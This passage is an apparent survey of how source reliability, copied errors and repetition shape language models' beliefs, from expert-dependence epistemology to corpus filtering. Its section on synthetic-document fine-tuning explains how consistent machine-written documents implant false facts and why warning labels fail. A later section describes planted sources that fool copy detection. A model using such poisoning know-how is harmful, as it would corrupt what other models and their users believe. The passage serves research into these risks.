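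Philosophers have debated the same problem as a question about experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice should choose between two experts who disagree, and whether it matters that one of them has more supporters. Goldman's main example is a guru with blind followers. If expert X believes a claim H and Y believes it too, the novice should multiply the odds on H by

When sources X and Y both believe a claim H, the odds that H is true should be multiplied by [P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, H true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, H false)]. The second factor is how much Y's agreement adds once we know what X believes, and it equals 1 if Y simply repeats X whether or not H is true.

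If Y follows X blindly, Y believes whatever X believes, so both probabilities in the second bracket are 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y follows X 40 percent of the time, provided that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". An example is a blogger who repeats a random selection of an encyclopedia's claims.

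Y adds evidence only if it is more likely to repeat X's true claims than its false ones. Suppose a textbook repeats 90 percent of an encyclopedia's true claims and 60 percent of its false ones. The second bracket is then 1.5, and the textbook's weight is 0.41, compared with 1.39 for an independent summary.

John Pollock replied to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, a novice may assume that experts' opinions are independent of one another given the truth, and may therefore go by how many experts hold each view. Goldman answered that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person, so independence is a poor default. Goldman's argument is the stronger one for text on the web, since even scientists readily copy one another's references.

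Other critics went further. In 2006, Coady argued in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that nobody had managed to define a kind of dependence that makes an opinion worthless. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett explains Lackey's argument using the example of a student, Chad, who copies an exam answer from Beth. If Chad checked the answer first, or made sure that Beth was good at logic, then Chad's copying it is some evidence that it is right. Lackey agrees that Chad's answer adds no evidence if Chad copied blindly, but attributes this to Chad's irrationality rather than to the dependence.

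Goldman's formula can account for the student who checks. Checking makes Chad more likely to copy a right answer than a wrong one, which raises the second bracket above 1, and Goldman had explicitly allowed for people who test someone else's reasons before adopting a belief based on them. Barnett's answer to Lackey covers agreement between perfectly rational people. In Barnett's example, one person tells the sex of chickens by their head movements and millions of others do it by their strut. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time. The one person judges a passing chicken female, and the millions judge it male. If nobody misapplies either method, the odds are even, because the millions are all reporting the result of one test. Barnett concludes that if an observer could have predicted with certainty that people would agree, their shared opinion counts for no more than one person's.

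No one in the chicken case copied anyone. Dietrich and List make a similar point about trials in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. Jurors' votes are independent in the sense the usual theorems require only if the latest common cause of the votes is whether the defendant is guilty. In a courtroom, the latest common cause is usually the evidence the jurors have all seen. Likewise, if a hundred scholars each read the *Santa Clara* headnote carefully and nothing else, their agreement is excellent evidence of what the headnote says, but it is hardly better than one scholar's report as evidence of what the Court held. Their articles might have no sentence in common, in which case removing copied pages from a corpus would leave all hundred in place.

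### Estimating reliability without the answers

The formulas so far require p, but auditors can check only a small part of what a model reads. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate reliability from the pattern of agreement alone. The method was developed for patient records, where several observers may record the same fact differently and nobody knows the true value. It starts from a guess at the true answers, such as the majority view, and estimates how often each observer is wrong. It then uses those error rates to update the probabilities of the true answers, giving more weight to more accurate observers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Each observer has a separate error rate for each true answer, so the method can account for a doctor who often misses a disease but rarely reports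 one that isn't there.

Computer scientists later applied the same idea to websites and databases under the name *truth discovery*. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with three invented sources listing the birthplaces of six politicians. Sources 1 and 3 list Kenya for Barack Obama, and Source 2 lists Hawaii. Each source lists a different birthplace for Gandhi. For the other four politicians, Source 2 is in the majority every time, Source 3 three times and Source 1 once.

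A majority vote picks Kenya. Five questions have a majority answer. Source 1 agrees with it on two of them, and Sources 2 and 3 agree on four each, so their yes-or-no weights are −0.41, 1.39 and 1.39. In the next round Kenya scores 1.39 − 0.41, or 0.98, and loses to Hawaii with 1.39. Source 2 now matches the chosen answer on all five questions, so it becomes the best source and its answer for Gandhi's birthplace, Porbandar, wins. Hawaii and Porbandar are both correct, and Li and colleagues give the same answers.

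This success depends on the weights allowing for only one possible wrong birthplace. If they allow for two or more, Source 1's weight becomes positive and the answer becomes Kenya, because two sources are then less likely to have made the same mistake by chance. Neither version of the calculation accounts for the real reason many sources give Kenya, which is that people repeated a rumour.

All of these methods need most sources to be right most of the time. On yes-or-no questions, the data fit just as well if every answer is reversed and every reliability p becomes 1 − p, and only the assumption that sources are better than chance rules that out. When all the sources agree, nearly every method returns their shared answer, so it cannot correct an error that every source repeats. Li and colleagues mention that some researchers remove such questions beforehand because they are of little use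 in determining which source is better.

### Catching copies by their mistakes

Two accurate sources agree often simply because both are right, so shared correct answers say little about copying. Shared mistakes are much better evidence, as with the repeated misprints in physicists' references, and Dong and colleagues turned this idea into a formula in 2009. In one of their experiments they assumed a 20 percent chance that any two sources were related, a 20 percent error rate, 100 possible wrong answers to each question, and copiers who copied 80 percent of their entries. Under those settings,

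- each correct answer that two sources share multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2;
- each wrong answer they share multiplies the odds by about 400;
- each question on which they differ divides the odds by 5.

A single shared mistake raises the odds that one source copied another from 1:4 to about 100:1. In an example from *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015), two sources that share four correct state capitals are still 79 percent likely to be independent. *Data Fusion* (2015) notes that little overlap doesn't prove independence either, because a copier may take only a small part of its data from any one source.

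The factor of 400 depends on the question having many possible wrong answers. A yes-or-no question has only one, and the factor falls to 4.2. Shared odd details are better evidence of copying than a shared popular error. Two blogs that both describe *Santa Clara* as a ruling on corporate personhood may have made that natural mistake independently, but if both also repeat the misread figure of $800 a mile for the fences, they probably both go back to the faulty transcription.

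After estimating the probability of copying, the method discounts the votes. Suppose three sources agree, each pair has a 40 percent chance of being related, and copiers copy 80 percent of the time. The first source counts as one vote, the second as 1 − 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.68, and the third as 0.68², or 0.46. Together they count as 2.14 votes instead of three.

Dong and colleagues tested ways of weighing agreement on 24,364 listings of computer-science books from 877 online bookstores, which often disagreed about who wrote a book. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A simple majority vote got 71 percent of the author lists right. Weighting the stores by estimated accuracy got 79 percent right, discounting copies got 83 percent, and doing both got 87 percent. A vote among just the ten stores that others seemed to copy most was right only 58 percent of the time.

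Weighting sources by accuracy while ignoring copies can do harm, even though it helped with the books. In simulations where 80 percent of the sources were copiers, it did worse than a simple majority vote. A source with many copies wins the vote, so it looks accurate, gains weight and wins the next round by more. Copy detection can fail in the same way, because sharing an answer hardly counts as evidence of copying until the method classes that answer as wrong. Dong and colleagues therefore look for copying from the first round, before the votes have settled.

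They also tried to deceive their method by adding dishonest sources to 25 honest ones. A thousand sources that copied everything from one original failed to get a single false value accepted, but four succeeded when the original was right about everything else and the others copied it only 80 percent of the time. Several good textbooks that share one mistake would look much like those four sources.

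### Knowledge-Based Trust

In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) at Google made the largest attempt to score the web this way. They used 16 programs to extract 2.8 billion simple facts from more than two billion web pages. Each fact had three parts, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". The team then estimated the accuracy of the pages and the truth of the facts together, in alternating steps like Dawid and Skene's. Most errors came from the extraction programs rather than the pages, so the team estimated the two error rates separately to keep a program's mistakes from lowering a page's score. This gave scores for 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites.

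The trust scores barely correlated with PageRank, Google's measure of how prominent a page is in the web's network of links. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15 percent by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust. The team also checked 100 random sites with trust scores above 0.9 by hand. They judged 85 trustworthy, and only 20 of those had a PageRank above 0.5. Popularity is evidently a poor substitute for accuracy when choosing training text or building a retrieval system that weights documents by reliability.

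The method is weak for secondary accounts of rulings and studies because it scores a site on whatever facts the programs can extract, and these may be trivial. Twelve of the 100 sites failed the check because too many of their facts were trivial. For example, a Hindi film site stated that its films are in Hindi. A legal site could earn a high score for the dates of cases while misdescribing their holdings.

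The method also treats websites as independent. The researchers knew that some sites copy others, but considered detecting copying among billions of sources an unsolved problem. If most sites repeat an error, the method will tend to accept it, raise the scores of the sites that repeat it and lower the scores of the correct sites.

Outside information can break this circle. When Dong and colleagues set the sources' initial accuracy by comparing their claims with Freebase, a large public database, the average squared error in the estimated probabilities fell from 0.105 to 0.054. Part of that improvement may have come from also using Freebase to grade the results. No comparable database records what courts held or what studies found, so the initial accuracy values would have to come from checking secondary sources against the primary texts.

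## What ordinary training teaches a model about its sources

The ideal reader described in the last section weights each source by its record and discounts copies. Next-token prediction doesn't require either, but a model could still learn to favor good sources as a side effect, because accurate text helps predict other text. An encyclopedia's account of Cleopatra helps a model predict biographies and exam papers, while a made-up story about her in a forum post helps it predict almost nothing else.

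Researchers test for this side effect with artificial data, so they know which source is right. They count a model as *believing* a claim if it answers related questions as though the claim were true.

### Random tags on true and false definitions

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments done mainly on the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open model from 2023. The researchers chose 4,000 famous people and wrote six questions about each, covering gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. They replaced the names with random strings, or aliases, so that the model could not recall the answers. If "xyz" stood for Cleopatra, the training text contained a question about what xyz did, with the answer "Queen".

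Separate documents defined the aliases. Each consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tag was a random string of six characters that stood for a source. One tag always came with true definitions, in which the name fitted the answers about that alias, and the other always came with false ones. A false definition might identify "abc" as Socrates, for example, when the answers placed abc in the United Kingdom. The tags had no meaning beforehand, so the model could learn how reliable they were only by connecting definitions with answers in other documents.

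Training had two stages. The first was 20 passes over definitions with each tag, along with questions and answers. The second was ten passes over definitions of new aliases for new people, about 320 for each tag, with no questions. In this stage every definition was true, even those with the unreliable tag. The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases.

The model got more answers right for aliases with the reliable tag. The gap was small on the six ordinary questions and larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias. It persisted over 20 runs with new tags and aliases. Relying more on one set of definitions did not lower the loss in the second stage, because that stage contained no questions. The loss on the definitions was also nearly the same for both tags, so the model had learned to predict both sets about equally well, but it used the reliably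 tagged set more when it answered. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this *implicit meta-learning*, meaning that the model learns how to learn from each source although nobody designed the training for that purpose.

The researchers also varied how well the tags predicted truth. When each tag was right half the time, the tags had no effect on the model. As they became more informative, the gap between how much the model relied on each tag's definitions grew. At 95 percent, the model relied more on the reliable tag's occasional false definitions than on the unreliable tag's occasional true ones, even though answers in its training data contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones. A model could likewise give too much weight to the few mistakes in a textbook that is nearly always right.

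Larger models showed more of the effect, which first became noticeable in Pythia at one billion parameters. This makes sense, since a model can't detect a false definition unless it has already learned, for instance, that Socrates did not live in the United Kingdom. Llama 2 7B, another 2023 model, showed the effect too. The paper also counts T5-3B, a model with a different design, as a replication, but its appendix describes the results as unclear, and two-stage training produced no effect on a harder set of questions about books and films.

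The effect also depended on word order, appearing reliably only when the name came last. When the tag came last, it had no effect on the model's answers to direct questions about names and a weaker effect on its answers to the other questions. In ordinary prose, writers often name their source at the end of a sentence.

Some definitions in the second stage had a third tag, which the model had never seen before. On the direct question about names, the model did better with these than with the reliable tag's definitions, and this result has no explanation yet. When the researchers combined both stages into one, the model again did better with the reliable tag. The experiment therefore shows that a bad record can make the model believe a source less, but not that a good record makes it believe a source more than an unfamiliar one. The first stage may have mainly taught the model to disregard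 the unreliable tag, but then the model should have done equally well with the new and reliable tags.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues partly explain the mechanism. At each step, training computes a gradient, the direction to change the weights to better predict the current text. After the first stage, the gradient for a new definition with the reliable tag pointed in much the same direction as the gradients for the matching questions, so learning the definition also moved the model toward the right answers. The match was weaker for definitions with the unreliable tag. The finding depends partly on the measure, since the effect appears in the angles between gradients but not in the distances between them.

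The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict which tag had come with an alias's definition from the model's internal activity as it answered a question about that alias. With the usual word order, the classifier did no better than guessing. Apparently, the tag affects how much the model learns from a definition, but the model does not recall the source when it answers. Asking such a model where it learned something would probably not reveal the source either.

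In this experiment, "reliable" means only that a tag's definitions agree with the other documents in the training data, which happened to be correct. If most of the questions and answers about *Santa Clara* in a corpus repeated the headnote, the same process would teach a model to distrust the historians. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise this danger and mention conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings as possible causes.

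### Forty thousand documents on one false fact

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found that models were much less sensitive to sources. It used *synthetic-document fine-tuning*, which trains a finished model on many machine-written documents that all treat the same claim as true. The main model, Llama 3.3 70B, has about 25 times as many parameters as the Pythia model.

For each of 24 false facts, the researchers began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact was true. A second model turned this into 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook chapters, averaging about 500 tokens each, and revised them once. The researchers then trained Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. Some of the facts were plausible, such as a golfer deciding in 2022 not to move to a new league. Others were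 subtle technical errors or plainly absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance.

Repeating a sentence isn't much evidence of belief, so the researchers tested whether each false claim affected the model's answers on related tasks. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Without mentioning the claim, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also tested whether the model would keep to the claim when challenged. In one test they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. The researchers also trained simple classifiers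 on the model's internal activity to see whether the model represented false facts in the same way as true ones.

Most of the false beliefs passed most of these tests, although the absurd ones were fragile. A stricter version of the classifier, run on a smaller model, separated most of the implanted facts from true ones, but not the most plausible ones. Instructing the model to believe a claim, without further training, produced a belief that the model abandoned under pressure.

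In an appendix, the team tested whether the documents' credibility mattered. They rewrote the finished documents in four ways: with well-known people and institutions, with believable fictional ones, with no names or affiliations, and in everyday language instead of technical terms. The first three versions worked equally well. The everyday version was somewhat weaker, mainly on a test that used technical language. The rewriting had also made those documents more generic.

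Consistency and directness mattered far more than realism. Researchers started with poor documents that contained contradictions, vague references to the claim and leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]", then improved one quality at a time. Making the documents consistent with the description of the false world substantially strengthened the model's belief in the claim, and so did stating the claim more clearly and directly, but making the documents more realistic had little effect.

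The variety of the documents affected how deeply the model held the belief. When the researchers replaced the varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of the description, the model still gave the false answer to direct questions, but applied it much less to indirect ones. An error in a court's headnote gets this kind of variety when it passes into textbooks, lecture notes, news stories and exam answers. Even if they all come from the same sentence, these documents would probably implant the error more deeply than the same number of near-identical web pages.

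In the most surprising tests, the team put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also listed the false statements. Both versions reduced belief in the absurd facts but had little or no effect on belief in the others. The model learned those other claims even though it easily identified the warning when shown such a document and asked whether the document was trustworthy.

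Asking the model to play a role did work. In training conversations, Slocum and colleagues told the model that a set of facts was false and that it must pretend they were true. After they removed this instruction, the model no longer treated the facts as true. The same approach worked only partly in ordinary documents. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it normally answers. This matters for developers who hope to keep unreliable text in a corpus and simply label it unreliable.

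These results may well carry over to stronger models. Belief stayed level or increased with model size across several families of open models, from one billion to 72 billion parameters, and the method worked especially well on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the most capable model tested. Researchers still use the method as a baseline, and *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (November 2026) compares a less resource-intensive method against it.

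### Reconciling the two results

The difference in quantity may explain a good deal. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave the model one definition per alias, while Slocum and colleagues gave it 40,000 documents per fact. If a model treated every document as an independent source, then by the weights in the previous section, three documents that are each right 80 percent of the time would outweigh one reading of the primary text, as would 20 that are each right only 55 percent of the time. 40,000 documents would far outweigh it at either level of reliability.

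A simple experiment would be to repeat the comparison with 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Belief usually appeared in that range in Slocum and colleagues' tests, so credibility should make the most difference there, but they ran the comparison only on the full set. Saturation can't be the whole explanation, because credible names also didn't help on some of the harder tests, which still had room for improvement at 40,000 documents.

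A second explanation is that the names in Slocum and colleagues' documents had never been useful guides to truth. Stanford's name, for example, appears in accurate reports, advertisements, satire and misquotations. The random tags, by contrast, predicted truth perfectly, and the effect shrank when they predicted it less well. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) provide good evidence for this explanation in *Formality is Favored*. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B on biographies of invented people, some of which began with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper. The newspapers belonged to two groups that contradicted each other. For some of the people, the researchers added more biographies, most of which supported one group. For the rest, the model saw only one biography from each group. The model favored the better-supported group's claims about these people too. When the added biographies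 were evenly divided between the groups, it showed no preference.

A publication's name can affect which claims a model treats as true if training has linked the name to agreement with other text. Like Google's Knowledge-Based Trust, this training rewards agreement with the majority.

Credibility might also have had an effect too small to see in Slocum and colleagues' experiment. The gap between the random tags was small on ordinary questions, and measuring it precisely took 20 runs. Slocum and colleagues' 24 facts differed greatly in how easily the model accepted them, which would tend to hide a gap of that size.

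The failure of the warnings is harder to dismiss, because the model interpreted them correctly when asked. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a similar failure in a side experiment, where they skipped the first stage and replaced the random tags with "is" and "isn't". The model was more likely to treat the "is" statements as true than the "isn't" statements when they asked directly about names, but not when they asked about attributes such as a person's country, so even plain negation did not reliably keep it from learning the connection being denied.

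The experiments suggest that ordinary training can make a model weakly sensitive to its sources, but only through labels that have predicted agreement elsewhere in the corpus. Repetition can easily overwhelm this sensitivity. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found a similar effect with documents supplied alongside a question, where repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse a model's preference for institutional sources.

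### Formal writing as a stand-in for reliability

Style is one label that nearly every document has. Li and colleagues tested its influence by inventing 1,000 people and giving each two conflicting biographies. One biography appeared in five texts in one style, and the other in five texts in a different style. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B on both and compared the probabilities it gave to short statements of each version. Their preference score is the percentage of statements for which the first style's version was more probable, so 50 means no preference.

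| First style | Second style | Preference for the first |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Novel | 63.9 |
| Scientific report | Novel | 61.8 |
| Newspaper | Social media | 60.7 |
| Correct spelling | Misspelled | 59.5 |
| Scientific report | Social media | 59.1 |
| Newspaper | Scientific report | 50.3 |

Newspapers still beat novels by 64.8 to 35.2 when Li and colleagues phrased the test statements like a novel, so the preference did not come from a simple match between the training text and the test. The preference varied a lot with the kind of fact, with newspapers beating novels on 80 percent of birth dates but only 55 percent of employers. It also varied between models. Pythia 6.9B preferred newspapers to social media 77 percent of the time, while three other models of about seven billion parameters did so 57 to 61 percent of the time. Among Pythia models, the preference grew with size.

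Li and colleagues attribute these habits to the same process as in the case of the invented newspapers. In the pretraining corpus, formal and carefully spelled text probably agrees with other text more often, so the model learns more from it. Favoring such text is a reasonable rule of thumb and should help a model discount some rumors and careless posts.

It does little against the errors that matter most here. Davis's headnote is formal, correctly spelled and printed in the official reports. The medical articles that misstate about one source in six and the IRS's simplified publications are also formal. Perhaps the most informative result is in the last row of the table, where the model had no preference between newspaper style and scientific style, which is roughly the difference between press coverage of a study and the study itself. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the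 exact scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Scattered errors and consistent ones

Even a model that cannot judge reliability can learn the correct answer from mostly wrong passages if their errors differ. Suppose a corpus answers a question correctly in 20 passages and incorrectly in 80. If the wrong passages give ten different answers, eight times each, a model that reproduces these frequencies assigns a probability of 0.20 to the correct answer and 0.08 to each of the others, so the correct answer is the most likely one. If all 80 passages copy the same mistake, the model assigns 0.80 to the mistake and 0.20 to the correct answer.

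In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) asks whether training adds any preference for correct answers beyond this arithmetic. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 math problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. The errors were random in one corpus and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in the other.

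The usual test compares the probability of the correct solution with that of one incorrect solution. As the example shows, that test is biased, because a model that merely reproduces frequencies will pass it whenever there are several possible errors. Krestnikov therefore compares the correct solution with every error that his program could have produced:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error)].

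Each problem appears once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one, so a model that only reproduces frequencies scores exactly 50 percent, no matter how many errors are possible.

At 86 million parameters, the model modestly favored correct solutions over random errors but did not favor them over one consistent false rule. Against random errors, the correct solution had 59.0 percent of the probability. It would have had 77.6 percent in a comparison with a single error, and it was more probable than the incorrect solution in 87.4 percent of pairs. Against the false rule, that share of pairs was 48.8 percent. The slight shortfall from 50 came mostly from the incorrect solutions being shorter, which makes them more probable, and it nearly disappeared when Krestnikov compared solutions of equal length.

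Krestnikov repeated the comparison on larger models with a third kind of corpus. Its errors look varied, but a digit in each problem determines which wrong answer appears, so the model can learn to predict them. The table gives the correct answer's share in percent.

| Errors in the corpus | 418 million parameters | 1.12 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8 | 55.5 | 56.6 |
| One consistent rule | 50.2 | 49.5 | 49.3 |
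| Varied but predictable | 44.7 | 43.8 | 43.7 |

In a 474-million-parameter model, the correct answer still had 65 percent of the probability when compared only with the error that the pattern selected. The low share in the last row came from the other possible errors, so it does not mean that the models preferred the wrong answers in the corpus. The model may simply have been less sure of the arithmetic.

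Krestnikov also withdrew some claims from an earlier version of the paper because of the better measure. He had reported that a model's preference for the truth jumped when the errors followed two false rules instead of one. The percentage of pairs won did rise from 47 to 79, but only because the errors were split between two forms. The correct answer's share stayed at about 48 percent.

A copied error about a court case resembles the consistent rule in the way that matters most for this result. The copies all repeat the same false version, so the correct account has no advantage from false accounts contradicting each other. When readers misunderstand a court's opinion independently, their mistakes are more like the random errors, at least if there are many ways to get the opinion wrong.

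The *Santa Clara* error only partly resembles a false rule in arithmetic. A model that learns such a rule can predict the answers to thousands of problems, but the *Santa Clara* error concerns a single case, so the model has to memorize the wrong holding just as it would the right one. Some legal errors do follow a rule, such as always taking the headnote for the Court's decision. The true account of the case also fits Harlan's opinion, the dispute over the fences and the later cases that called the question undecided, while a correct sum has no such support. That support could favor the truth, and the fragility of Slocum and colleagues' absurd facts suggests that conflict with other knowledge matters. But a plausible misreading of an 1886 tax case conflicts with very little that a model has learned.

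Krestnikov also tested something somewhat closer to ordinary facts, using Wikipedia paragraphs in which he replaced names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan". Models of up to 86 million parameters preferred the true paragraph in 46 to 49 percent of pairs, again no better than chance. But models sometimes favor the correct answer even when the error is consistent. When a false rule made only the first multiplication in a problem wrong, they preferred the correct answer 55.6 percent of the time, and Krestnikov has no explanation for the difference. These experiments suggest that it matters whether errors are consistent or scattered, but they can't predict how often a large commercial model repeats a legal error.

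Consistent errors did more damage as they became more common. When 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, the models preferred the false solution in 72 percent of pairs, and when 80 percent did, they preferred it in 90 percent. Random errors did less damage. Even with four randomly wrong solutions for every correct one, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 36 percent of the probability, compared with the 20 percent expected from frequency alone.

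### Frequency and belief in real corpora

Evidence from outside the laboratory is less direct, because researchers rarely know how often a corpus repeats a particular error and can't retrain a commercial model without that error. Some early evidence came from TruthfulQA, a 2021 set of questions about common misconceptions. According to Krestnikov's summary, the test showed that models reproduce falsehoods that are common among people, as one would expect if training has no built-in preference for truth. The models it first tested are long out of date.

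*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tests models at different points during pretraining. The researchers first show a model claims that are obviously true or false, such as the Renaissance having begun in Japan. They then test it on misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as a day on Mercury being longer than its year. A model that has learned to recognise what sounds true will do badly on this second set. During pretraining, the models switched back and forth between tracking what was true and what merely sounded true, so more pretraining does not reliably correct popular errors.

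The most detailed study of a real corpus concerns government-controlled news. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles based on government scripts and about 199,000 articles from an official news app. They searched for long passages from these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus drawn largely from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent, 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3 to 24 percent.

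Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news websites. The rest came from other sites where the text had spread, so a model that had learned to distrust official web addresses would still have been trained on most of this text from other addresses.

Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, additional pretraining on Chinese documents. When asked in Chinese, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favorable answer about the Chinese government than the original model almost 80 percent of the time. Unscripted state-controlled news on similar topics and dates had a weaker effect, as did ordinary Chinese web text. The original model called China an autocratic country, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, it denied this and called China a democracy.

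The stronger effect of scripted news fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that consistent, direct repetition implants beliefs best. But scripted articles may also have made more favorable claims, so this isn't a clean test of that idea. Llama 2 had seen little Chinese text before, which probably made it easier to influence. The team repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1.

Researchers could not alter the training data of commercial models, so they compared the models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants judged pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing which language each prompt was in. They rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favorable to the government 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China, and about half the time for other questions. Across 37 countries where most of the world's speakers of the country's main language live,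 models also tended to give more favorable answers in the local language where the press was less free.

These comparisons are suggestive but can't isolate state media as the cause, because people writing in Chinese may differ from people writing in English for many other reasons. They also measure favorable language, not factual error. Waight and colleagues argue that the six studies are stronger together than any one of them, and the training experiment shows that the proposed cause can produce the effect.

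The original audits covered models from 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues have since repeated three of the studies on newer models for a companion website. Every newer model still answered questions about Chinese leaders and institutions more favorably in Chinese than in English, and the newer models completed distinctive state media phrases more often than the older ones.

*State Media Influences LLM Responses*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI website, summarizes the study inaccurately. It says the human judges compared answers from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, but the paper reports that they judged GPT-3.5 and that language models judged the other systems. The article gives the 75.3 percent figure correctly, so a reader who checked only the number would not notice that it belongs to a different model.

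## Filtering, deduplicating and rebalancing the training corpus

Models tend to learn what their corpus repeats most consistently, so one remedy is to change what the corpus repeats. Developers already edit their training text heavily by dropping documents that look poor, merging duplicates and deciding how often the model will see each source. They mostly choose these steps to raise test scores, so any effect on propagated errors is incidental. To see what that effect is, suppose a corpus contains 200 pages about a ruling, and 60 of them repeat the same error.

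### Dropping pages that look poor

A filter that keeps half the pages regardless of their accuracy leaves about 30 wrong pages in 100, so the error is as common as before, at 30 percent. If the filter keeps a share *a* of the correct pages and a share *b* of the wrong ones, the wrong share becomes

60b / (60b + 140a),

which falls only if the filter keeps correct pages more often than wrong ones. A filter for polished writing that kept 60 percent of the wrong pages and 40 percent of the correct ones would raise the wrong share to 39 percent.

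The best-documented filter of this kind produced FineWeb-Edu, a public training corpus. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) started from 15 trillion tokens of web text. They had Llama 3 70B score 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5, then trained a much smaller model to predict those scores. Running it over the whole corpus took 6,000 hours of processor time. They kept pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9 percent. A minimum score of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

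The filter improves test scores. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 33 percent for one trained on the same amount of the unfiltered corpus. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46 to 57 percent.

But a high score doesn't mean that a page is accurate. Llama's instructions were to award points for relevance to school subjects, coherence, clear writing and resemblance to a textbook, but not for truth. Llama was given only the page, so it could have recognised a false statement only from what it had learned in its own training. Penedo and colleagues aimed the instructions at school level to keep Llama from favouring highly technical pages, and reserved the top score for text "devoid of any non-educational or complex content", so a clear school lesson that repeats the *Santa Clara*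 headnote should score higher than Harlan's opinion. Filtering also reduced the share of business, finance and law in the corpus.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how far such scores depend on style. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the manner of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same, and scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two later ones from NVIDIA. All three gave the rewritten pages higher scores on average. Between 5 and 7 percent of the pages rose from a score of 2 or less to the pass mark of 3. (The paper's abstract gives FineWeb-Edu's share as about 7 percent, but the main text gives 6 and assigns the 7 to an NVIDIA classifier, so even an author's own summary can misstate the original.)

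Human graders applied FineWeb-Edu's instructions to 100 of the pages and scored them 0.77 points lower than a Llama model did. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most with rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller. The classifiers also process at most 512 tokens at a time, so unless a developer splits up long documents, they will score a judicial opinion by its opening, which in the official report of *Santa Clara* is the headnote.

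Newer filters score more qualities. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) rates German web pages separately for coherence, information value and educational quality, again with small models that imitate a Llama model's scores. *DataMan* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses fourteen criteria, including "Accuracy". This criterion covers grammar, spelling, unclear references and precise expression, so a well-edited page that misstates a court's holding could get full marks. Choosing training text by this criterion raised a small model's average test score from 44.9 to 47.7, while choosing it for consistent style raised the score slightly more, to 48.7.

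Other developers train a classifier to tell a trusted reference set from ordinary web pages. The reference set for *MiniCPM4* (2025) includes teaching materials, pages that a language model rated highly and textbook-style text that a language model wrote. As Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) explain in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, an ideal classifier of this kind ranks pages by how much likelier they are to appear in the reference set than in the crawl. That ratio can be split into two factors:

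[P(style | reference) / P(style | crawl)] × [P(claim | style, reference) / P(claim | style, crawl)].

If the reference set repeats an error as often as similarly written web pages do, the second factor is 1 and the error doesn't affect which pages the filter selects. If the reference set repeats it more often, the filter is more likely to select pages that contain it.

Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on text chosen this way. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' answers to school science questions but often made them worse at predicting the reference set. The researchers conclude that the filter helps by removing noise and that its quality score is close to a measure of similarity in style or subject. The filter is therefore useful against spam and broken pages but does little to remove factual mistakes in fluent text.

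### Dropping whole kinds of source

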